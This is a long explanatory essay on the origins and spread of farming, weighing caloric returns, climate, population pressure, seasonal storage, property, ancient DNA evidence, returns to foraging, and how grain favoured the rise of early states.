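Growing a crop is only part of the work. In a Mexican village in 1944, an hour in the fields produced 1.58 kg of maize. After storage losses and seed for the next year, 1.35 kg remained, and the edible part contained about 3,900 calories. Grinding it with stone tools would have taken another 2.3 hours, which reduces the return to about 1,170 calories per hour of total work. Bowles raised this estimate to 1,260 because the first farmers probably had more land.

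On average, farming returned 1,041 calories per hour of work, 63% of the 1,662 returned by foraging. That share fell to 58% or 59% when Bowles allowed for the wait between planting and eating and the risk of relying on a few crops. "When you add it all up, it was not a bargain," he says in WGBH's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013).

The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. The highest forager figure, 2,629 calories, is a reconstruction for the Great Basin, a dry region of the western United States. It averages the returns from many wild foods without weighting them by how much of each people ate. Excluding this figure, farming returns about 73% as much as foraging. Another of the five forager figures comes from a single antelope drive in 1917. The lowest, for the Hadza of Tanzania, is below five of the 15 farming estimates.

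None of the 15 estimates is for wheat or barley, the main cereals of the first farmers in Southwest Asia. Bowles made a separate calculation for einkorn, an early wheat, and found that farming it and gathering it wild gave about the same return. But he lists no labour for clearing or sowing, so the calculation probably overstates the return from farming.

Most of the other biases favor farming in the comparison, which strengthens his case. The later farmers had metal tools and crops that people had improved over thousands of years, while recent foragers live on poorer land than many ancient ones did. Early farming may have been only slightly less productive than foraging, but it is unlikely to have been much more productive.

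A little farming could have been worthwhile even if farming returned fewer calories per hour than foraging on average. Suppose a family gets 3,000 calories an hour from its best wild foods and 800 from its worst. If a garden returns 1,000, the family gains by tending it instead of gathering the worst foods, but loses if it gives up the best ones. This explains why foragers might have started gardens, but it is harder to explain why some of them came to depend on crops.

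### Too many people, too little game

Mark Cohen argued that foragers took up farming because they had become too numerous to live on wild food, an explanation Diamond borrowed. The economist Ester Boserup argued more generally that growing populations make people work their land harder, even if each hour of work then produces less. Hunters who have killed most of the large game nearby must turn to small animals and seeds, which take more effort.

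*Spread of the cycles* describes how rising population density could lead people to farm. As more people search the same land, they find less food per hour of foraging. Early farmers with land to spare could clear another plot and get about as much per hour as before. Above a certain population density, some farming becomes worthwhile, and if the population falls, people can return to foraging.

Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, argue that populations grow too fast for population pressure to explain when farming began. If a region starts with 1% of the people it can feed, and its population can grow by 1% a year when food is plentiful, it will be 99% full in about 920 years. People with modern abilities had existed for at least 30,000 years before anyone farmed, so they must have run short of food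 many times.

The objection refutes the idea that population pressure built up slowly across the world until farming became necessary, but local shortages could still have been a motive. In the Levant, gazelle became scarcer and men became shorter before farming began, which fits a growing shortage of good food. But Richerson and colleagues see no general sign of worsening hunger just before major changes in how people got food. If the first cultivators usually had plenty to eat, population pressure would be a poor explanation of why they began.

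*The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis for the Adoption of Farming* proposes that population growth pushes people into larger settlements. Farming may have spread because it eased the tensions of living together, without producing more food from the land.

### A climate steady enough for crops

Richerson and colleagues argue that farming was impossible during the last ice age. The climate was dry and could change sharply within a decade or two. Off the coast of California, sea temperatures swung by about 8°C, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene, the warm period that began about 11,600 years ago. Floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade. A group that began to specialise in one plant would have lost it before learning to live on it. The air also held less carbon dioxide, about 190 parts per million compared with 250 at the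 start of the Holocene, which slowed plant growth.

The shift to a steadier climate and higher carbon dioxide after the ice age best explains why people on several continents began farming within a few thousand years of one another, after none had done so before. Firm evidence of people living on crops during the ice age would refute this explanation. The economist Andrea Matranga objects in *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024) that places near the Equator had suitable climates for tens of thousands of years, yet nobody there took up farming in that time. Richerson and colleagues cite evidence that tropical rainfall was also highly variable during the ice age, and carbon dioxide was low everywhere.

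A steady climate made farming possible but did not give people a reason to farm. Foragers in California and much of Australia lived in the same stable Holocene and had not taken up farming when Europeans arrived. Richerson and colleagues treat these as places where farming was slow to develop, because they think it was compulsory only "in the long run". That part of their theory is hard to test, since any region without farmers can be said to have needed more time.

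### Less food, but enough in winter

An average return per hour also doesn't show when the food arrives. Matranga argues that foragers settled down to store food for the lean season, accepting less food overall in exchange for a steadier supply, and that settled life then led to farming.

Suppose a family can gather food on a hill or in a valley. The hill provides 180 baskets of food in summer but only 20 in winter, when the valley provides 40. If the family moves to the valley each winter, it eats 220 baskets a year. If it stays on the hill all year, it gets only 200, but it can store 80 baskets in summer and eat them in winter, which gives it 100 in each season.

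| | Summer | Winter | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving with the seasons | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| Staying and storing | 100 | 100 | 200 |

An extra basket of food matters far more to a hungry family than to a full one. Matranga captures this by assuming that doubling the food eaten in a season always adds the same benefit, however much the family started with. The better plan is therefore the one with the higher product of summer and winter food. That product is 180 × 40 = 7,200 for moving and 100 × 100 = 10,000 for storing, so the family is better off storing, although it eats 9% less over the year.

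Whether a family should settle depends on the climate. If summers were less rich and winters less harsh, so that a moving family ate 130 baskets in summer and 90 in winter, moving would score 11,700 (130 × 90). Staying put, with 100 baskets in each season, would still score only 10,000, so the family should keep moving.

Whether storing is better than moving also depends on keeping the store safe. In the original example, storing still scores 9,200 if the family loses 10% of what it stores, but moving is better once losses exceed about 35%.

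By 12,000 years ago, changes in the Earth's orbit had made northern seasons more extreme than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. Matranga found that places where the gap between summer and winter temperatures was 8°C wider adopted farming about 1,500 years earlier, in his preferred analysis. When he compared only places close together, differences in rainfall seasonality mattered instead. The evidence on how farming began is thinner, because he had only seven independent cases. He tested four predictions in each case, such as that people stored food before they farmed, and 22 of the 28 held.

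Storage and settled life may have made farming easier, but people did not need them to start farming, and some had them for millennia before they farmed. In Mexico and eastern North America, people started growing plants before they settled down. In Japan, people lived in permanent villages and ate many plant foods by about 11,000 years ago, according to Richerson and colleagues, but left no clear evidence of domesticated crops until after about 3,000 years ago.

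There is some skeletal evidence that farming made the food supply steadier. When a child resumes rapid growth after a period of hunger, a mark called a Harris line can form in the long bones. Matranga reports that these lines became rarer with farming in five of seven comparisons. In the central Ohio Valley, the average fell from 11 lines per person to four, while height fell by about 3 cm. Fewer lines could mean fewer hungry seasons, but children who were always underfed might also have few lines because they never had enough food for a growth spurt.

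Storage protects people against a predictable winter much better than against a run of bad harvests. Bowles calculated that, under most of his assumptions, farmers would have gained little or nothing by holding grain for a second year, because pests, rot and theft would have cancelled out the extra security. *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution* associates denser settlement with crop failures and famine. Farmers may therefore have escaped hunger every winter, a benefit a family could see within a year, but suffered a disaster every few decades.

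### Who owned the harvest

A family has little reason to plant if everyone in camp can eat the crop. Mobile foragers commonly share food, and wild herds are hard to claim as property. In *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* (2019), Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi argue that people were unlikely to take up farming unless they already recognised a right to keep what they possessed. They think a few groups of settled foragers recognised this right and became the first farmers.

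Farming would then have strengthened ownership rules, because a field or a tethered goat is easier to guard than wild food scattered over a wide area. A family could gain from crops even if they returned no more food per hour of work than foraging. In a 2016 working paper, Bowles and Choi add that clearer ownership would have reduced conflict within the group.

The argument addresses a real problem, since families lose stored food to theft and sharing as well as to rats. But property rules leave few traces. People in what is now Jordan built grain stores between 12,000 and 11,000 years ago, according to KUNC's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013), but a granary does not show whether its contents belonged to a household or a village. Evidence that the earliest farmers shared fields and stores would count against the theory. The mobile cultivators of Mexico would also count against it, unless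 they too had rules about who could harvest a plot.

### Feasts, beer and children

People may also have grown crops for feasts. The archaeologist Brian Hayden has argued that ambitious hosts did this to win allies and prestige. Grain would have been especially useful for brewing beer, so hosts may have grown it even though hunting deer gave more calories per hour. Feasting could explain small plots of prized plants. But if early crops were mostly everyday food or a reserve for lean times, rather than luxuries, feasting was at best a minor reason for farming.

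*Bread and Other Edible Agents of Mental Disease* discusses a more speculative idea, that digesting cereals releases substances with mild opioid effects, and that these effects made people want more cereals and helped them tolerate crowding. But foragers had eaten wild cereals for thousands of years without becoming farmers, and the idea does not explain why people elsewhere domesticated squash or root crops.

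A more practical reason to farm is that children can help at a younger age. They can scare birds off a field, weed and watch goats before they are able to hunt large game. Bowles used records from a Gambian village to estimate the value of extra land. The records included farm work by children under 11, and he counted an hour of it as a third of an adult's. If children help to feed the household sooner, parents have less reason to limit how many they have.

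Children eat for years before they can weed, so a couple deciding whether to plant would have waited a long time to benefit from their children's labour. Child labour therefore better explains why farming families grew and kept farming than why they began. It wouldn't explain even that if forager children worked just as much, and among present-day Agta foragers, adolescents do as much work outside the camp as men.

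These explanations are mostly compatible. The stable climate best explains the timing. Different people could have started planting because of scarcity, seasonal hunger or the wish to own a reserve, and no single motive fits every region.

### How sensible choices could do harm

Families who took up farming could have chosen well by their own standards and still left people worse off, perhaps because the harm fell on their descendants. A growing population can take generations to use up a larger harvest, so the first farmers and their children could have eaten well all their lives.

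This is the best-supported account of how food per person fell, because it follows from the rise in births and the limits of the land. But researchers can seldom date burials closely enough to compare a village's founders with their great-grandchildren, so the early period of plenty is mostly inferred.

Other harms appear only when many people make the same choice. A hundred households foul a spring that one would barely affect. Each newcomer gains company and protection while adding only slightly to everyone's risk of infection. In New Scientist (2011), Bowles points out that early farmers may have been unhealthy because they lived close to one another and their animals, even if farming was a good way to get food. The late spread of many infections in Eurasia supports this. People could suffer these harms within their own lifetimes and could sometimes escape by moving away, as many eventually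 did from Çatalhöyük.

The person who decided to farm may also have gained while others in the household lost. Adults who chose farming were already too old for it to stunt them, but the harm often fell on children. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* notes that child malnutrition is very common among today's subsistence farmers and that the stresses of early farming may have acted most strongly early in life. Women's heavy grinding work and the short stature of women in northern Linearbandkeramik villages suggest that husbands and sons sometimes did better than wives and daughters, though not everywhere.

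Rulers are a poor explanation for the start of farming, because elites who lived off other people's grain appeared much later. Bowles and Fochesato (2024), in *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality*, find that large wealth differences became lasting only at the end of the Neolithic, at least 4,000 years after farming began. They suggest that earlier farmers actively resisted such inequality.

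Finally, people may have had no good alternative. If game had already become scarce, farmers could have been worse off than their grandparents but better off than if they had kept foraging. Comparing skeletons from before and after would then make farming appear to have caused a decline that it had lessened. This explanation is plausible for the Levant, but the evidence that scarcity drove people to farm elsewhere is weak. Scarcity probably became a stronger reason later, once expanding farmers had taken the best land.

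Many of the first cultivators may have benefited from growing crops. *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering to Plant Domestication* describes the change as a series of small steps, each of which gave people more food or a more secure supply. In Mexico, people grew squash about 10,000 years ago, some 4,000 years before maize and beans began to support full-time farming. They still hunted and gathered most of their food, so they lost only a few days' work if the squash failed and could stop gardening if they disliked it.

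## How farming spread and why few populations went back

Although early gardens were easy to give up, farmers eventually held most of the world's good land, and few of their communities returned to foraging. Farming could spread when farmers had large families and moved onto new land, when foragers copied their farming neighbours, or when the two groups merged. Foragers who freely copied farming presumably saw something good in it, but if farmers simply outnumbered foragers, the spread of farming is no evidence that anyone preferred it.

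### The wave of advance

In Europe, the farther a place was from Southwest Asia, the later farming generally arrived. Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman (2005), in *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe*, used dates from 735 early farming sites to estimate that farming advanced by 0.6 to 1.3 km a year. At that pace it took more than 3,000 years, or about 100 generations, to reach the north-west.

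Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza had explained this steady pace in the early 1970s, using a model that R. A. Fisher devised for the spread of advantageous genes. In this wave-of-advance model, farmers at the edge of settled land have many children, who move short distances in every direction. Those who head back find the land full, while those who head outward find room and have many children in turn. The edge then advances at a constant speed:

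speed = 2√(*rD*)

Here *r* is the yearly growth rate of the farming population where land is still plentiful, and *D*, the diffusivity, measures how fast people scatter. Davison, Dolukhanov and colleagues, in *Multiple Sources of the European Neolithic*, use a growth rate of 2% a year and a diffusivity of 12.5 square kilometres a year:

speed = 2 × √(0.02 × 12.5) = 2 × √0.25 = 1 km a year

If generations are 32 years apart, that diffusivity means people typically settle about 40 km from where they were born. Quadrupling either the diffusivity or the population growth rate doubles the speed at which farming spreads. The number of people the land can eventually hold doesn't affect the speed, because the crowded villages are far behind the advancing edge.

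Isern, Fort and Vander Linden (2012) explain in *Space Competition and Time Delays in Human Range Expansions* that the simple formula overestimates the speed because it ignores the years that children spend with their parents before they can move away. Researchers correct for this by dividing the speed by 1 + *rT*/2, where *T* is the length of a generation. With growth of 3.2% a year, a diffusivity of 12 km² a year and a generation of 32 years, the speed falls from about 1.2 to 0.8 km a year. For plausible values, Pinhasi and colleagues predict 0.6 to 1.1 km a year, which is close to what they observed.

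Growth of 2% or 3% a year is much faster than archaeologists find for whole regions. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* reports regional rates mostly below 0.5% a year. The two figures are compatible because, in the model, only populations at the edge have to grow fast.

But a good match between predicted and observed speed does not prove that farmers moved. Davison and colleagues point out that the same kind of equation can describe the spread of an idea. They also infer that pottery spread through eastern Europe at about 1.6 km a year among people who still foraged, so a steady advance does not require farming. In southern Africa, the Neolithic way of life spread at 1.4 to 3.3 km a year, and *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition* attributes that spread mainly to copying. The same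 paper attributes about 40% of the spread in Europe to copying, but ancient DNA has since made that figure very hard to defend.

### How few foragers copied

Neolithic Europeans would have had only farmer ancestry if farmers had replaced Europe's foragers without mixing, but forager ancestry would have survived if foragers had mostly copied farming. In *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) simulated people who moved, had children and sometimes learned to farm, and compared the results with the DNA of 618 ancient Europeans. In that DNA, farmer ancestry fell by about 7.6 percentage points for every 1,000 km from the expansion's starting point in Anatolia.

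The simulations matched this decline if about one farmer in 1,000 converted a forager to farming each year. They also matched it if there was no conversion but nearly 2% of matings were between farmers and foragers. Conversion and mating leave the same genetic trace, so each figure is a maximum that assumes the other did not happen. Conversion at the one-in-1,000 rate would have made farming advance only about 0.5% faster.

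A lot of forager ancestry can survive even when few foragers copy farming. Suppose that new recruits from foraging make up 5% of the farming population each time it advances 100 km. After 3,000 km, the original farmers' share of ancestry is down to 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, even though farming spread almost entirely because farmers moved. For this reason, LaPolice and colleagues warn against assuming that farming spread by copying in places where ancestry hardly changed, such as within Southwest Asia.

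Nobody knows how far prehistoric people moved in a lifetime, so the simulations rely on an assumed distance. But the estimate of learning stayed near one in 1,000 when the team changed the map, the death rates or the routes that farmers took. The estimate does not show why so few foragers converted. They may have disliked farming or rarely met farmers, or farmers may have kept them out. Some who did convert may have had no choice.

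Farming spread more slowly near the North Sea. Isern and colleagues attribute this to larger forager populations, which left less room for incoming farmers. Others point to the climate, since crops from Southwest Asia grew poorly in cold, wet conditions. Both could be true, because land that was bad for wheat could still be rich in fish and game.

### A merger in the Low Countries

Communities along the lower Rhine and Meuse took up farming with less population replacement than most of Europe. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, studied the genomes of 112 people who lived there between 8500 and 1700 BC. In most of Europe, the arrival of farmers replaced 70% to 100% of local ancestry, but people in these wetlands and river valleys kept about 50% forager ancestry until around 2500 BC, some 3,000 years later than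 in most other regions. For much of that time they grew some crops but also hunted, fished and gathered.

The other half of their ancestry came mainly from farming women. All 43 men with usable Y-chromosome data had inherited their Y chromosomes from foragers, while 50 of 71 maternal lineages probably came from farmers. The most likely explanation is that forager communities took in women from farming villages, who brought knowledge of crops and animals. Both marriage between friendly neighbours and capture would leave this pattern.

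Simply copying farming cannot explain a change in half of a population's ancestry. This is better described as a merger, in which foragers kept their communities and added farming to what they already did. They could be selective because the wetlands fed them well and were hard to plough. Where foragers had a real choice, they seem to have wanted some farming without depending on it.

### How a practice can win while lives get worse

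Cultural group selection occurs when a practice spreads because groups that have it grow faster, take more land or attract more imitators than groups that lack it. According to *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, this requires that groups differ in their institutions or typical behaviour and that these differences spread unevenly between groups. Both conditions can hold without people being better off.

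Imagine a region where farmers are 1% of the population. Foragers have 40 births and 40 deaths a year per 1,000 people. Farmers have 50 births and 45 deaths, so they lose more people but still grow by 0.5% a year. If nobody changes from one way of life to the other, the ratio of farmers to foragers after *t* years is:

farmers / foragers = (1/99) × 1.005^*t*

For farmers to grow from 1% to 99% of the population, the ratio of farmers to foragers must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. This takes about 1,840 years. The last column of the table is based on an assumed welfare of 10 for a forager's life and 8 for a farmer's.

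| Years | Farmers' share | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9.98 |
| 460 | 9% | 9.82 |
| 920 | 50% | 9.00 |
| 1,380 | 91% | 8.18 |
| 1,840 | 99% | 8.02 |

In the example, average welfare falls by nearly a fifth, but only because more and more people are born into farming families. Nobody is worse off than their own parents, so a person living through the change would have had no decline to notice or resist.

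The example favors farmers. An advantage of 0.5% a year is high for a whole region over many centuries, and an advantage of 0.1% would take about 9,200 years to produce the same change. Farmers also cannot multiply 9,801-fold on the same land, so they must keep moving into new territory. Foragers already use much of that territory, and their lives may get worse as a result.

Critics can object that the calculation does not depend on groups. The result would be the same if every farming family had more surviving children than every foraging family, whatever their neighbours did. Differences between families would then be enough to explain the spread.

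Defenders of group selection can reply that it includes this kind of growth. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of the theory, counts higher reproductive rates as a group-level process when they let one group outcompete another or fill empty land sooner. This definition settles how to use the term but doesn't establish whether the group itself affected the outcome.

Farming may benefit a family only when its neighbours cooperate. Bowles and Choi argued that a family gains little by planting if everyone in camp may eat the crop. Rules that protect fields and men who defend a village also depend on the community, not on one household. To test this, researchers would need to know whether families who farmed did better even when their neighbours did not farm. Ancient DNA can show who had descendants buried in the same cemetery, but it cannot yet provide that comparison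 for the first farmers.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that selection explains much of human culture. According to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, he argues that people learn from many others and from their own experience, so a practice seldom passes down a clear line from parent to child. This objection applies less to early farming in Europe than to most practices, because farmers' children became farmers and few other people did. It applies more in the Low Countries, where people combined what they learned from farmers and foragers.

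There is therefore good evidence that the growth of farming populations helped spread farming in Europe, while group selection in the strict sense remains plausible but unproven. This distinction doesn't matter much for welfare. Whether families or whole groups were competing, the winners left more descendants, but not necessarily because they lived better. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* notes that practices can also spread by social learning, much as a virus does, whether or not they benefit the people who adopt them.

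### What made it hard to leave

Lock-in occurs when abandoning a practice would leave people worse off than keeping it, because of what they have built on it. For farmers, the most obvious example was a larger population. Davison and colleagues assume that a square kilometre could support 3.5 farmers but only 0.07 foragers. At those densities, a village of 300 farmers would need about 86 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of about 5 km. Feeding the same 300 people by foraging would take nearly 4,300 square kilometres, a radius of 37 km.

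That larger circle has room for 50 such villages. If they are already there, the first village cannot expand into it, and its own territory would feed only six foragers. On a rich coast like the ones Childe described, with more than one forager per square mile, 300 people could live within 16 km, so the trap would have been much weaker.

Even if a village had too many people to return to foraging as a whole, a single family could have moved to the woods and lived well, provided few others did the same. Population size is therefore a better explanation for why whole populations kept farming than for why any one person did.

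A lack of foraging knowledge also made it harder to go back. A child who grows up weeding and herding may never learn to track game or recognise hundreds of wild plants. But early farmers often kept hunting and fishing for centuries or millennia, so this probably became a serious problem only later. Farmers also cleared woods, and their animals ate plants that wild game needed, which made the land nearby poorer for foraging.

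Neighbours may have been the most lasting obstacle to returning to foraging. If a village abandoned its fields, another village could take them, along with the springs and the best hunting ground. Births closer together also meant more mouths to feed, and rulers later had their own reasons to keep farmers in place.

Cases where the population fell may help show whether people kept farming because they had to or because they were content with it. If they farmed only because there were too many of them to live by foraging, a large enough fall in population should have allowed them to go back.

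### After the collapses

*Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* reviews settlement evidence that also shows the collapses Downey and colleagues found among Europe's early farmers. Shennan (2009), in *Evolutionary Demography and the Population History of the European Early Neolithic*, thinks the first farmers of central Europe quickly filled the good land before their numbers fell. However, *Tracing long-term demographic changes* estimated population from settlements and found no steep fall after the early growth in central Europe or southern Scandinavia, so it is uncertain how sharp the collapses were.

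Even a severe population collapse might not have allowed everyone to return to foraging. If farmland supported 50 times as many people as wild land, the population had to fall by 98% before all the survivors could live by foraging. If it supported 20 times as many, the population had to fall by 95%. Losing half the population would have left more land for each farmer, which is a reason to keep farming.

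After a severe population decline in the Paris Basin, the next people buried in a large tomb at Bury, north of Paris, were mostly descended from farmers further south. This finding comes from 132 usable genomes reported in *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues, 2026). People had stopped burying their dead there around 3000 BC, and the forest had grown back before burials resumed. Simulations ruled out the later group descending only from the earlier one, though some mixing could have occurred.

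The land had recovered, so clearing the forest had not permanently prevented foraging. But farmers from elsewhere moved in before a large foraging population could form. In Scandinavia, farming communities also disappeared, and people with ancestry from the Eurasian steppe replaced them. Individual farming communities could fail completely without ending farming, because others could replace them. A few survivors may have foraged in the new woodland, but they would have left little for archaeologists to find.

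### People who gave up crops

In Britain, people seem to have kept farming but grown much less grain. In *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, Stevens and Fuller (2012) used more than 700 direct dates from crops and wild food plants. They argue that cereals arrived around 4000 BC, but that between 3300 and 1500 BC people lived mainly from livestock. The population also fell, and they suspect a changing climate was the cause. Cereal growing then expanded greatly in the Middle Bronze Age.

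Bishop, in *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, tests this account against plant remains from Scotland and disputes that it applies to the whole of the British Isles. Some communities probably kept growing cereals, so it is safer to say that people reduced cereal farming than that they abandoned it.

If Stevens and Fuller are broadly right, people could do without grain for many centuries, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that cereals had trapped them. But they turned to herding, not foraging. Olalde and colleagues report that newcomers from the continent replaced at least 90% of the local ancestry in Britain from about 2450 BC, so most of the Bronze Age people who took up cereals again were not descended from those who had given them up.

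Some farmers probably became foragers. Olalde and colleagues mention returns to hunting, gathering and fishing in parts of Scandinavia and the Baltic. A better-known case is the Mlabri, a people of about 300 in northern Thailand who lived as nomadic foragers until recently. Foragers elsewhere usually share few maternal lineages with the farmers around them, but *Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group* found that the Mlabri lineage also occurs among farming hill peoples. The Mlabri have very little genetic diversity, as expected if a handful of people founded the group recently. The oral tradition of a neighbouring farming people also places the Mlabri's origin only several hundred years ago, according to *An Evolutionary Road Less Traveled* (2005).

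Waters (2005) objects in *Comment on “Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group”* that almost everyone in those highlands combines gardening with foraging, so the founders may have shifted the balance between the two instead of switching from one way of life to another. Stoneking, Pakendorf and Oota (2005) answer in *Authors' Reply* that the Mlabri, unlike their neighbours, have no record or memory of gardening. *Genetic evidence supports linguistic affinity of Mlabri* notes that the original study left out the peoples living closest to the Mlabri. The best explanation is still that the Mlabri descend from people who farmed, though those people may never have depended on crops alone.

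The Ache of Paraguay may be another example. Accounts differ on whether they descend from farmers who fled into the forest and lost the skills of farming, or from people who had always foraged and adopted a farming people's language. *Hunter–gatherer genetics research* reports that some researchers favour descent from farmers because of the Ache's genetic ties, but that the question needs more work.

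The Mlabri and perhaps the Ache were small groups with forest to move into, as one would expect if population size and neighbours kept larger populations from returning to foraging. A community with room could go back, but for a crowded region it was close to impossible. We can't tell from this how many farmers would have left if they could.

### Did wheat domesticate humans?

Before Harari joked that wheat domesticated humans, the archaeologist David Rindos argued in *The Origins of Agriculture* (1984) that crops and people had evolved together without anyone having to plan it. People who gather a wild plant scatter some of its seeds and may clear away its competitors. Plants that do well under this treatment become more common near people, who then eat more of them and tend them more carefully. Over many generations, the plants come to depend on human help and people on the harvest. Rindos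 compared this with the relationship between ants and the fungi they cultivate, which also developed without planning.

Wheat evolved in ways that led people to carry it across much of the world, and growing it changed people's work, their settlements and eventually some of their genes. When wheat fed more farmers, there were more people to sow it, so the wheat and human populations could grow together even if the farmers' lives got worse.

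Farmers chose which plants to sow, even if they could not foresee the result, whereas wheat had no aims and did not choose which people would breed. Some foragers in the Levant had settled in houses before anyone domesticated wheat, so wheat did not first bring people into houses.

Wheat also depended on people more than people depended on wheat. Domesticated wheat needs people to sow it, while people could live on rice, maize or herds, and many Britons apparently ate little grain of any kind. Farmers in crowded regions could not easily give up producing food, whichever crops or animals they raised. Saying that wheat and people came to depend on each other fits the evidence better than Harari's version and doesn't assume that one side's gain was the other's loss.

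## Grain, inequality and the early state

Diamond blamed farming for despotism as well as hunger and disease. But if a family goes hungry because a ruler takes part of its harvest, the ruler is responsible, even if the ruler could not exist without farms. People farmed for thousands of years before the first states appeared, which helps to separate the harm done by farming from the harm done by states.

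### Six thousand years without a state

In Southwest Asia, people were sowing wild grain between about 9500 and 8500 BC, according to Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*. States, meaning central governments whose officials rule many communities, came about 6,000 years later. Nature's *Changing tides ushered in the world's first civilization* dates the formation of city states to some 5,000 years ago. *Crop cycles and hierarchy* (2022) cites the political scientist James Scott for the view that most of humanity came under centralised government only around the seventeenth century.

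States cannot have caused the harms of those first six millennia, such as the strain on women's toes and knees at Abu Hureyra or the enamel defects at Çatalhöyük. They are a more plausible cause of later harms. Infections that spread from person to person became common in Eurasia only about 2,500 years ago, and much of the long decline in height in Asia happened under states.

### Measuring inequality by house size

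Inequality can exist without a state, so researchers need a way to measure it in villages that left no written records. They often use the floor area of houses as a proxy for wealth, and summarise the differences with the Gini coefficient:

Gini = average difference between two houses / (2 × average house size)

The average difference covers every pair, including each house paired with itself. A score of 0 means that all houses are the same size, and scores near 1 mean extreme inequality. A village with four houses of 40 square metres and one of 130 scores about 0.25. If the largest house grows to 210 square metres, the score rises to 0.37.

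Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, measured 47,019 residential structures at 1,173 sites worldwide. They dated each site relative to when farming became common nearby.

| Time relative to local farming | Sites | Average Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Before or without farming | 121 | 0.22 |
| First 1,500 years | 367 | 0.25 |
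| 1,500 to 3,000 years after | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 to 4,500 years after | 241 | 0.34 |
| More than 4,500 years after | 103 | 0.37 |

Inequality rose only slightly in the first 1,500 years. Almost all the later increase came in settlements that belonged to networks of larger and smaller places, especially those at the top. Inequality in small farming villages outside such networks stayed at about 0.25 for thousands of years.

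The averages come from a different mix of places in each period. Central Mexico supplies nearly a third of the sites from 1,500 to 3,000 years after farming began, and Britain about two-thirds of those from the next period. Some of the increase may therefore reflect differences between regions. But a gap between the top and bottom settlements opened in Asia, Europe and the Americas, which is harder to explain that way.

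Inequality was also higher where land was scarcer than labour. While good land is plentiful, a poor family can clear another field. Once people depend on terraces, drained fields or irrigation, a family that inherits the best land has a lasting advantage.

Genetic research published in 2024 also found no sign of stratification among central Europe's first farmers. Even if families were equal to one another, those in some northern villages of the same culture may have treated girls and boys unequally.

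Some foragers were less equal than the average farming village. Kohler and colleagues found scores as high as 0.38 among 16 settlements of fishing peoples on the north-west coast of North America. Mayshar and colleagues describe Californian foragers who moved into permanent villages and became more socially complex when they began to dry and store salmon. Storing food may therefore have mattered more for inequality than growing it.

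### Why rulers preferred grain

The usual explanation for the origin of the state is that farming produced a surplus, meaning more food than farmers themselves needed, which could then support craftsmen, soldiers and rulers. Adam Smith, Friedrich Engels, Childe and Diamond all argued this. Malthusian dynamics make it doubtful, because if extra food leads to extra people, little is left over for anyone to take. Foragers also became better at getting food over time, and Mayshar and colleagues point out that this increased their populations without producing kings.

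In *Against the Grain* (2017), Scott argues that the kind of crop mattered more than the amount of food. Wheat, barley, rice and maize grow above ground in fixed fields and ripen at a predictable time, so a tax collector knows when to come and can measure, carry away and store the harvest. Farmers can leave many roots and tubers in the ground until they need them, and cassava rots soon after harvest. Roots and tubers are also about 70% water, which makes them heavy to transport for the food they provide.

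Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) quotes Scott asking why there were no lentil, potato or cassava states. Lentils complicate the question because, like grain, they keep well. Mayshar and colleagues raise the possibility that such foods did not need long storage.

Farmers today still consider theft when they choose crops. Mayshar and colleagues cite research in Malawi, where many women, particularly single women, prefer bitter, poisonous varieties of cassava. These varieties need much more preparation, but thieves are less likely to steal them.

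Scott thinks villagers at first pooled grain and field labour voluntarily, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *The birth of city states and government itself didn't happen like we thought* (2017). This made them dependent on central stores and used to supervision. By 3000 BC, city states had kings, taxes, compulsory labour and punishments. In Scott's account, early states also captured workers and tried to keep them, because fields and canals were worth little to a ruler without people to work them. Opie and Atkinson report in *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago* that he saw the first states as protection rackets.

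Much early writing concerns rations and labour, which supports this picture. But scribes worked for the institutions that collected the grain, so their records are a poor guide to life in villages that officials seldom reached.

The valley from the earlier Malthusian model shows how a tax can create a surplus. It produces 2,000 rations a year and has 2,000 people, so nothing is left over. Suppose a ruler starts taking 500 rations a year. Each person now has 0.75 of a ration, births fall to 37.5 per 1,000, deaths rise to 42.5, and the population begins to shrink by 0.5% a year. It settles at 1,500 people, who each have one ration again, while the ruler still collects 500.

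Under these assumptions, a steady tax leaves farmers hungrier only while the population is falling. Any lasting loss of welfare must come from other things the state does, such as forcing people to work or fight. In reality, harvests would shrink somewhat with fewer workers, and a ruler who demanded the same amount after a bad harvest could cause famine at any time.

### Comparing grain with roots and tubers

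Mayshar and colleagues tested whether grain or productive land better explains the rise of rulers. They first used the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of 1,267 societies recorded before they had industrialised much. It ranks political organisation on five levels, from communities with no authority above them to large states. Societies that relied mainly on cereals ranked 0.7 of a level higher than others.

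That difference doesn't show whether growing grain helped rulers emerge or rulers made people grow grain. Because rulers could influence what people planted but not the climate, Mayshar and colleagues used climate to estimate how many more calories a hectare would yield from the best cereal than from the best root or tuber.

Where this advantage was one standard deviation larger, societies were about 21 percentage points more likely to rely on cereals, and they ranked about 0.245 of a level higher. If climate affected political organisation only through the choice of crop, the effect of relying on cereals would be:

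0.245 / 0.209 ≈ 1.17 levels

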